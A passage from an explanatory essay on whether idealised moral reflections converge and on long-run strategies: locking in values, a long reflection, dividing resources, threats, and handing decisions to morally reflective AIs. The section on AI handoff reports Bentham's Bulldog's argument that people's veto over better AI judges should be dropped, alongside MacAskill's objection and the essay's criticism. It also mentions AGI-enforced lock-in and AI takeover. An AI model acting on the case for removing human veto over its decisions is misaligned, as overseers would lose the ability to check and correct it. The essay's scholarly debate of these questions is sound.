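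One reason to doubt convergence is that people have not yet reflected much, and small differences between them could grow. Two walkers who leave the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. Technology could widen the gap, since some people might enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and then alter them, while others remained as they are. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together, which defenders of convergence deny. Still, it shows that present agreement is weak evidence for either side.

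Past moral change is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights. Most people who live in them regard this as progress, but that history also shaped their values, so they would probably have approved of wherever it led. Forethought suggests several explanations that give no reason to expect the trend to continue. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently, for instance if the industrial revolution had begun in China, and other planets would have had different waves. These values may also suit industrial economies that depend on human labour, or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely.

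A total utilitarian might not regard the last two centuries as clear progress. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion inhabitants, most of them presumably glad to be alive. People have also built factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. Where moral progress is real, it has often depended on victims who could protest and organise, which neither chickens nor people who do not yet exist can do.

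People also don't always want to act on what they would think after reflection. Forethought describes someone buying a birthday present for his partner who suspects that, after countless years of moral thought, he might no longer be able to justify giving his partner's interests special weight. Few people in his position would cancel the present. Explaining the reasons to them might not help. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

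The essay's main argument is metaethical. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. They might not care about it, as externalist realists allow. Or, if believing a moral truth always motivates people to some extent, they might avoid learning truths that would work against their interests. If realism is false, people have less reason to find the view that is correct for them alien, but also less reason to agree with anyone else.

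Forethought pays particular attention to views on which value depends on idealised preferences. If everyone had to use the same idealisation procedure, their results might be similar. But people usually hold such views because they doubt that any moral standard is objectively correct, and it would be odd for them to make an exception for a standard of idealisation. *Should we expect moral convergence?* makes the same point, calling an objective procedure the kind of "spooky metaphysics" that proponents of these views hoped to avoid. Forethought sees two sources of divergence if people instead each reflect however they prefer.

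The procedures have "free parameters", choices that the basic idea of idealisation leaves open, such as how much weight to give simplicity and how far people are willing to move from their present views. The resulting moral theories have free parameters too. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still need to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, including experiences no human could have. Shared human preferences are little help with questions that no human has faced.

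Two civilisations that would probably agree on any one free parameter may still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten parameters, independently of the others, the chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With fifty parameters, it is about 0.5 per cent. Assuming independence may understate the chance of agreement, because how a civilisation settles one question may influence how it settles others.

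Two civilisations need to agree on every parameter to endorse each other's futures only if small differences lose much of the value. Forethought starts from the claim that few possible futures achieve most of the available value, which means that a nearly correct theory can still lead to a poor future. But on a bounded view with modest requirements, the two civilisations could set dozens of parameters differently and still be satisfied with each other's results. Forethought therefore makes a stronger case against separate reflections converging than against their approving of each other's results.

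Experience might settle the parameters if certain experiences reveal their own value to whoever has them. Civilisations that try enough experiences should then come to want the same ones. The draft on moral convergence favours a view of this type but says that some part of it is almost certainly wrong. Forethought finds a similar view somewhat plausible and adds that the best experiences might be impossible for people to have without ceasing to be themselves, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human while remaining a bat.

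William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay with Fin Moorhouse, used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10 per cent. He raised his estimate in large part because people with different values might trade with each other, but he remains pessimistic about widespread agreement.

### When another civilisation should inherit the future

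In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Christiano considered when people should be content for a different kind of mind to take their place. He separated this from the question of whether such a mind deserves sympathy. Most people would think it wrong to torture an intelligent alien, but they could still see no value in the future the alien wanted to create.

The same issue arises if humanity dies out and other animals survive. Higher intelligence might then evolve again in the billion or so years that the Earth can still support life. *Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests that if we expect convergence, and think our own civilisation is doing worse than a typical one would, we might think the newcomers as likely as we are to reach the right values.

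How much we would lose depends on what we expect from both our own descendants and the newcomers. Suppose our descendants have a 30 per cent chance of ending with the values we would hold after ideal reflection, and the newcomers have a 10 per cent chance. With c = 0.01, our descendants' future is worth 0.307 and the newcomers' is worth 0.109, so replacement would lose about two-thirds of the expected value. With c = 0.9, the figures are 0.93 and 0.91, and replacement would lose about 2 per cent. If values drift at random, both civilisations have the same chance, so by this measure the only losses from replacement are the deaths of everyone now alive and the delay before anyone takes our place.

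In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt argues that, if his thesis holds, the future would go well in the hands of any person, group or machine that started from a good enough point and cared about moral reflection. People might therefore try to teach an AI to reflect well, and point it towards either what humans value or the general idea of an evolved social intelligence. The second method carries the risk that social aliens who evolved elsewhere would not reach the same morality as us. He finds it frightening to aim an AI at the good with nothing to fall back on, because the plan might not fail gracefully. He is more interested in moral education as a backup, in case an AI meant to stay under human control ended up in charge.

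A low chance of convergence can also be used to argue for neglecting extinction risk. According to the draft on moral convergence, if that chance is one in a billion, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by only 1 in 100 billion. Efforts to improve people's values might easily achieve more. But this comparison counts only the best outcome. If c, the value of every other surviving civilisation's future, were even 0.01, the same reduction in risk would be worth at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is ten million times as much. The argument works only if c is almost exactly zero, or negative.

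One of the draft's early readers raised the more basic difficulty that if convergence is very unlikely, our own moral views are probably not on the right track either, and we are in a poor position to say what it would mean for the future to go well. This is a strong objection to a realist, who must hold that most of the diverging civilisations are wrong. Someone who holds the idealised-preference view can answer that our standard is the one that counts for us, but must then accept that the newcomers could say the same about theirs.

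In an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano discussed what message humanity might leave for an intelligent species that evolved millions of years after our extinction. The message could include advice on institutions that make it harder for a civilisation to destroy itself, and a warning about the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. It would be hard to place the message where anyone would find it, and its readers might share few of our concepts. Helping them makes sense only if their future would be worth something by our standards, or if we care about them for their own sake.

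A message could also change what their future is worth to us. If it included our moral arguments as well as our technical advice, the readers might come to share more of our values, which would raise p. But their run would no longer be isolated from ours, so any agreement would be less informative.

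## Choosing a long-run path when reflections may disagree

People may have to choose their long-run future before anyone knows whether careful reflections converge. They could fix the values they have now, or postpone every irreversible choice until they have reflected for a very long time. They could also divide the future among groups that reach different conclusions, or hand the decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument.

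### Why early choices may last

This would matter little if the effects of today's choices faded. Deaths, inventions and wars have eventually undone most attempts to control the future, and many people expect this to continue. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that history could still settle into one outcome, as a roulette ball comes to rest in one slot after an unpredictable spin. He expects several sources of change to disappear if people develop AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

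A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of robot police and soldiers, and store copies of it in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies had not drifted. The original would judge every later change to the state by the standards of the start, as the preserved Giovanni did for one man. Rulers might also stop ageing, or design citizens who never want to rebel, which would remove the need for spying. A religious zealot might edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

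A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can keep power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill's historical examples show that people in power often try to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed their Mass. The English case also shows that a successor could quickly reverse such a policy. History is therefore better evidence that rulers will want to fix their values than that they will succeed, and his case for their success depends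 on the new technology.

He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. But a narrower range of futures can have the same average value as a wide one. For the estimate to guide action, people must also be able to predict which early choices would raise the average, and he gives less support for that.

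### Fixing present values

MacAskill explains why someone might lock in values on purpose. If liberals leave the future open, fascists may eventually control it, so refusing to lock in liberal values can seem reckless. The AI researcher David Duvenaud seems to endorse some version of locking in present values, according to *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

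A policy of fixing present values does not depend on separate reflections converging. It appeals most to people who expect reflection to end somewhere that the starting self would reject. Critics point to the values that earlier societies would have fixed. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. It would be surprising if ours were the first society to make no comparable mistake.

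It is also unclear what the policy would preserve. Giovanni's present values do not settle whether he may buy the suit, so an AI that enforced them would have to decide for him. People could lock in only a few minimal norms and leave the rest open, but MacAskill warns that such an agreement could lead by steps to a much more thorough one.

### The long reflection

*What is existential security?* sets out three phases that the philosopher Toby Ord proposes for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). People would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential is low and stays low. In the second phase, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, they would work out which future would be best. They would try to bring that future about only in the third phase. The reference entry *Long reflection* gives suggested lengths for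 the second phase ranging from centuries to millions of years.

In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before they settled other star systems. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is the same proportion as seven hours of an eighty-year life. Before settling other stars, people would commit themselves only to changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. But Christiano found that even simple improvements strengthen some of a person's desires against others, so these changes are not entirely neutral.

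MacAskill hopes the reflection would find a goal that people with different values could all support. He does not rely on this, because the participants might instead decide that some questions have no resolution and agree on a compromise. If well-informed people still disagreed after so much time, he would become more doubtful that there was a fact to find. Agreement among them would be weaker evidence for such a fact than agreement between isolated reflections, because they would have influenced one another for thousands of years.

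Waiting is safe only if the yearly risk is extremely small. With a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, compared with about 99 per cent if the yearly chance were one in a million. Probably the most serious objection, recorded in the reference entry, is that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require the kind of irreversible choices that the reflection is supposed to precede. For example, a world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon might also be strong enough to decide how the reflection ends.

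*The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the proposal treats lack of time as humanity's main problem. It argues that people are not safe enough to oversee powerful AI or to serve as its model, so more time would let them elaborate their mistakes further.

*For A Deep Reflection* defends a faster version of the Long Reflection. It reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan, and accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. It suggests that a few years might be enough if AI does much of the thinking. A commenter replies that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain of reasoning that is never tested against the world probably contains a serious error. The commenter recommends that people reflect while they expand. Expansion would provide tests, but settlers would also be making some of the choices that Ord wants to postpone.

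### Dividing the future among several end states

If people expect to disagree even after reflection, they could divide the universe among themselves. MacAskill has suggested giving each of ten billion people perhaps a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good if people could enforce the division, but he worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it and waste their share.

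The benefit of dividing resources depends on how worth increases with resources. Suppose ten groups have reached ten different end states, and each considers the others' use of resources 0.01 times as valuable as its own use of the same amount. If worth is linear in resources, an equal division gives each group 0.1 from its own share and 0.9 × 0.01 from the others' shares, or 0.109. A lottery in which the winner takes everything also has an expected worth of 0.109 to each group, as does a random run with ten equally likely end states, so equal division removes the risk without raising expected worth.

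Now suppose each group gets most of what it wants from a small share. One formula with this property is v(s) = 1.02s/(s + 0.02), where s is the group's share of all resources. The figures below count only what the group does with its own share.

| Share of resources | Worth if linear | Worth by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
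| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An equal division now gives every group 0.85, while the lottery gives each an expected value of only 0.1 if the winner's future contains nothing the losers value. Ten groups that think each other's ideals worthless can therefore all come close to their own by dividing equally.

Forethought expects trade to improve on equal shares when groups want different things. Some may care about nearby stars and others about the total amount of matter, or some may want resources soon while others can wait. For example, people with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into the society they want and leave every other reachable galaxy to total utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one started with much less power.

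Two groups whose values are linear can gain from trade if they find a "hybrid good", one use of resources that serves both. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both blissful, which satisfies hedonists, and wise, which satisfies people who care most about wisdom. Suppose supporting someone who is both takes 1.2 times the resources needed for someone who is only one or the other. If the groups pool their resources, each gets 1/1.2, or about 0.83, of its ideal, compared with 0.5 if they split the resources equally. Pooling helps as long as the hybrid takes less than twice the resources. Forethought doubts that linear views will often allow this, because the most efficient way to satisfy each is likely to be very specific.

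Similar values do not always make trade easier. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob agree that worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Either could make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

A bargain also requires enforceable contracts, which Forethought thinks advanced AI could provide, and enough people with power for many moral views to be represented. A majority could still forbid whatever a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the banning of psychedelic drugs today, when a hedonist might consider them some of the best goods money can buy.

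The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich can satisfy many of their wants with few resources. Once they are millions of times richer, their remaining wants may be the ones that never diminish, such as a wish to collect galaxies. Forethought also suggests that reflection with AI advisers might lead more people to adopt linear moral views. People might therefore gain less from a bargain if they postponed it until after a long reflection, but if they made it earlier, they would not yet know what they wanted.

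### Threats

Groups that can make binding agreements can also make binding threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

A few executed threats could cancel the benefits of compromise. Suppose one of the ten groups gets a value of 0.85 from its tenth of the resources, but counts harms separately and loses 1 for each 1 per cent of all resources spent on carrying out threats against it. If the other groups spend 1 per cent, its total falls to −0.15, and it would prefer an empty universe. Even if nobody carries out a threat, morally scrupulous people may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

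If threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on some moral views. The clearest case is a view that sets an upper limit on value, lets goods make up for bads, and does not weigh bads much more heavily than goods. If people can prevent threats, the main remaining difficulty is with linear views. But Forethought is not sure that all groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. MacAskill argues that trade is a reason to be more hopeful about the future, but he sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

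### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that do moral philosophy and change their aims as a result. If the AIs discovered objective values, they would pursue them. If they found that there were none, they would act as a moral parliament, with votes in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In one example, totalists would have 50 per cent of the votes, people who hold a person-affecting view (roughly, that creating extra happy people is no improvement) 30 per cent, and critical-level theorists 20 per cent.

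The essay compares three futures. In the best, someone optimises the world for the right values. In the second, someone optimises it for a compromise among reasonable values. In the third, nobody optimises it for any particular values, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in control. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second and third are each worth less than a tenth of the one before, so the third would be worth less than 1 per cent of the best.

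People should hand over control only to AIs that have stable preferences, are willing to revise their values, are much more intelligent than people, and are better at philosophy than the best human philosophers. There should also be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims, and they should have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. The transfer could be gradual. For example, if people gave political rights to conscious digital minds, those minds might come to outnumber humans and make most decisions through ordinary politics.

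Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the results might seem alien to us, but argues that this is true of any future without lock-in, because values drift over long periods. Humans could also keep the solar system and leave distant galaxies to the AIs. However, not every change is equally acceptable just because some drift is inevitable. People have many chances to object when their values change over generations, and they lose those chances if a powerful mind makes the same changes in a decade.

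In one of the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill rejected a similar plan. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he said that telling obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He preferred that AIs supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, that people make the judgments, and that any transfer of decisions happen gradually. Bentham's Bulldog replies that giving people a veto over better judges would make decisions worse, much as Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a beginner could veto his moves.

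The comparison with chess leaves out the main difficulty, which is that anyone can see Carlsen win his games but we have no comparable way to check that an AI has reached the right moral view. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, so they would have to judge the AIs' reasoning instead, and they might favour AIs that reason as they do. Once the AIs had passed this test, people would ask them whether objective values exist, and would have to trust the reply for the same reason that Joe would have to trust galaxy Joe.

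To stop any company from imposing its own values, governments could require the leading AI models to agree on a plan before it goes ahead. This requirement would help protect against a power grab, but the models' agreement would be poor evidence that the plan was right. Stroganov's language models shared several values from the beginning, probably because companies had trained them in similar ways.

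The moral parliament raises the problem of convergence again, because its seats depend on what people would believe after ideal reflection. If one run of reflection would make Giovanni a totalist and another would make him a critical-level theorist, the AI would have to decide how to count him.

### What changes if reflections converge

How well each policy works depends on whether careful reflections agree.

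| Policy | If careful reflections converge | If they diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Fix present values | People lose a result that nearly all of them would have come to accept | People keep their present values, including the mistakes |
| Reflect for a long time | People find the shared answer, if they survive the wait | The result depends on who takes part and how they argue |
| Divide the future | Little is lost, because most groups use their shares alike | Most groups do well if small shares satisfy them or their aims are compatible, and nobody makes threats |
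| Hand over to reflective AIs | The AIs reach the shared answer sooner, if they reflect well | Someone has to choose whose reflection the AIs continue |

If most reflections would converge, reaching a safe state in which to reflect is nearly enough. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that 90 per cent of reflections would end in the values we would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose also that we value that outcome at 1 and any other end state at 0.01. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 0.009, and raising the chance that survivors reach our values by one point is worth about 0.008. If only 10 per cent of reflections would end in our values, the extra point of survival is worth about 0.001, while the extra point of reaching our values is still worth about 0.008. In that case, it matters much more which reflection happens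 and who takes part, though each group will want a different answer.

Safety may not be enough even if reflection goes well. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and careful, compassionate people never get control. If such people do control the future, he argues, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He is replying to the argument, sometimes made, that anyone worried about future suffering should still concentrate on preventing extinction, because later generations can reflect and then decide not to create anything terrible. Convergence among those who reflect would not help in cases where careful, compassionate people never get control.

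### Whether to plan for the convergent case

Nobody knows whether separate reflections would converge, but some people argue that we should mostly plan for convergence. Forethought compares three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a large share of all three converge. It thinks the second is less likely than people usually assume, because the preferences humans share seem too imprecise to pick out the same ideal future.

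If almost nobody converges, each person might seem to have a reason to seek power. Forethought tests this with invented figures. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be one hundred-millionth as valuable, by your standards, as it would be if you held all the power. Spending your life making yourself a hundred times more powerful might raise that fraction to one millionth.

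Suppose instead that reflections broadly converge, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and that the future would achieve 10 per cent of its potential if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 would then be worth 0.1/100,000, which is also one millionth. Forethought thinks someone who devoted a lifetime to the problem could do better than that. So even someone who considers both cases equally likely should mostly act as though reflections converge.

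MacAskill also thinks he would have less at stake if reflections diverge, because he expects his own considered values would then be closer to common sense and less concerned with the scale of the cosmos. Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the convergent morality thesis, discounts the divergent case because he expects even his own later selves to disagree about what they wanted. If so, he has little reason to prefer a future self's imperfect world to one that some other reasonable person would create.

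The commenter who questioned this discount argues that reflected values may stay close to people's present ones. The commenter adds that people who never agree could still get most of what they want through trade, or that one group could win control and get nearly everything it wants.

The point about trade is the strongest, because it shows that the stakes can be high even when reflections diverge. In the ten-group example, each group can achieve 0.85 under the formula above even though no two groups agree. Nearly as much is then at stake as if they converged, but different work is needed, such as preventing threats and keeping power widely distributed. If values are linear and no hybrid goods exist, each group gets only 0.109, and the case for discounting divergence is stronger.

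The commenter also warns that the discount involves "logical risk", which is difficult to handle in decision theory. Whether reflections converge is presumably a fixed fact about minds and arguments that nobody has worked out, rather than a matter of chance. People often justify high-stakes bets by saying that the wins will make up for the losses over many independent gambles. But if reflections diverge, everyone who planned for convergence will have made the same mistake, and no other gamble will make up for it.

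Ignoring the possibility that only humans converge would also be risky. In that case, handing control to AIs that reason differently could lose most of the value, while any careful group of humans would do well. Someone who planned only for broad convergence might not notice that the AIs' conclusions differed from humans' until after the transfer.

### Deferring to an ideal that may not be unique

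Someone unsure where reflection would lead could still try to act on a best guess about it. *Whose expected value?*, an essay about effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, proposes a rule for this called Ideal Reflection. Effective altruists often speak of "the" expected value of a project, although expected values are usually understood as one person's opinion. The essay suggests that they could mean the one an ideal version of themselves would assign, given the same evidence and vastly better reasoning.

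Let X and Y be unknown quantities, such as total welfare under two policies, and let E*[X] and E*[Y] be the ideal agent's expectations of them. According to Ideal Reflection, you should expect X to be greater than Y if and only if you expect E*[X] to be greater than E*[Y]. You can apply this rule without knowing what the ideal agent thinks, as long as you have some expectation about it. Following the rule might make people less confident, because they would have to allow for considerations that only a better reasoner would notice.

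The rule concerns beliefs about quantities such as welfare, but someone who holds the idealised-preference view could extend it to values. Suppose Giovanni must choose between holding a long reflection and dividing the future now. He can imagine two idealised versions of himself, whose ratings, invented for this example, are below.

| | Long reflection | Divide now |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised Giovanni A | 10 | 4 |
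| Idealised Giovanni B | 2 | 6 |

If only one of A and B is his true ideal, and p is the probability that it is A, the long reflection has an expected rating of 10p + 2(1 − p) and division has an expected rating of 4p + 6(1 − p). The long reflection is better if p is more than 0.4. But this assumes that A and B use the same scale. If B's ratings should all be ten times as large, the threshold rises to about 0.87, and the rule doesn't determine which scale is right.

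The calculation also assumes that there is one true ideal. *Whose expected value?* cites Carlsmith's argument that no single process of reflection is likely to be privileged. If A and B are equally legitimate, p can't be the probability that one of them is the true ideal. Giovanni could still use p as a share of votes in a moral parliament, but he would have to choose it himself. Or he could act only where A and B agree. If both rate extinction at 0, he should then avoid extinction, but he still can't choose between the two policies. The essay accepts that such indeterminacy may push people towards "cluelessness", the inability to say which of two actions is better overall.

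A commenter on the essay adds that the rule does not specify what people should value, or even guarantee that they can rank possible futures. The commenter thinks that effective altruists in practice cooperate by agreeing on methods and leaving their deeper disagreements vague, which amounts to a kind of moral trade. But once they have built organisations and careers on particular assumptions, those assumptions become harder to change.
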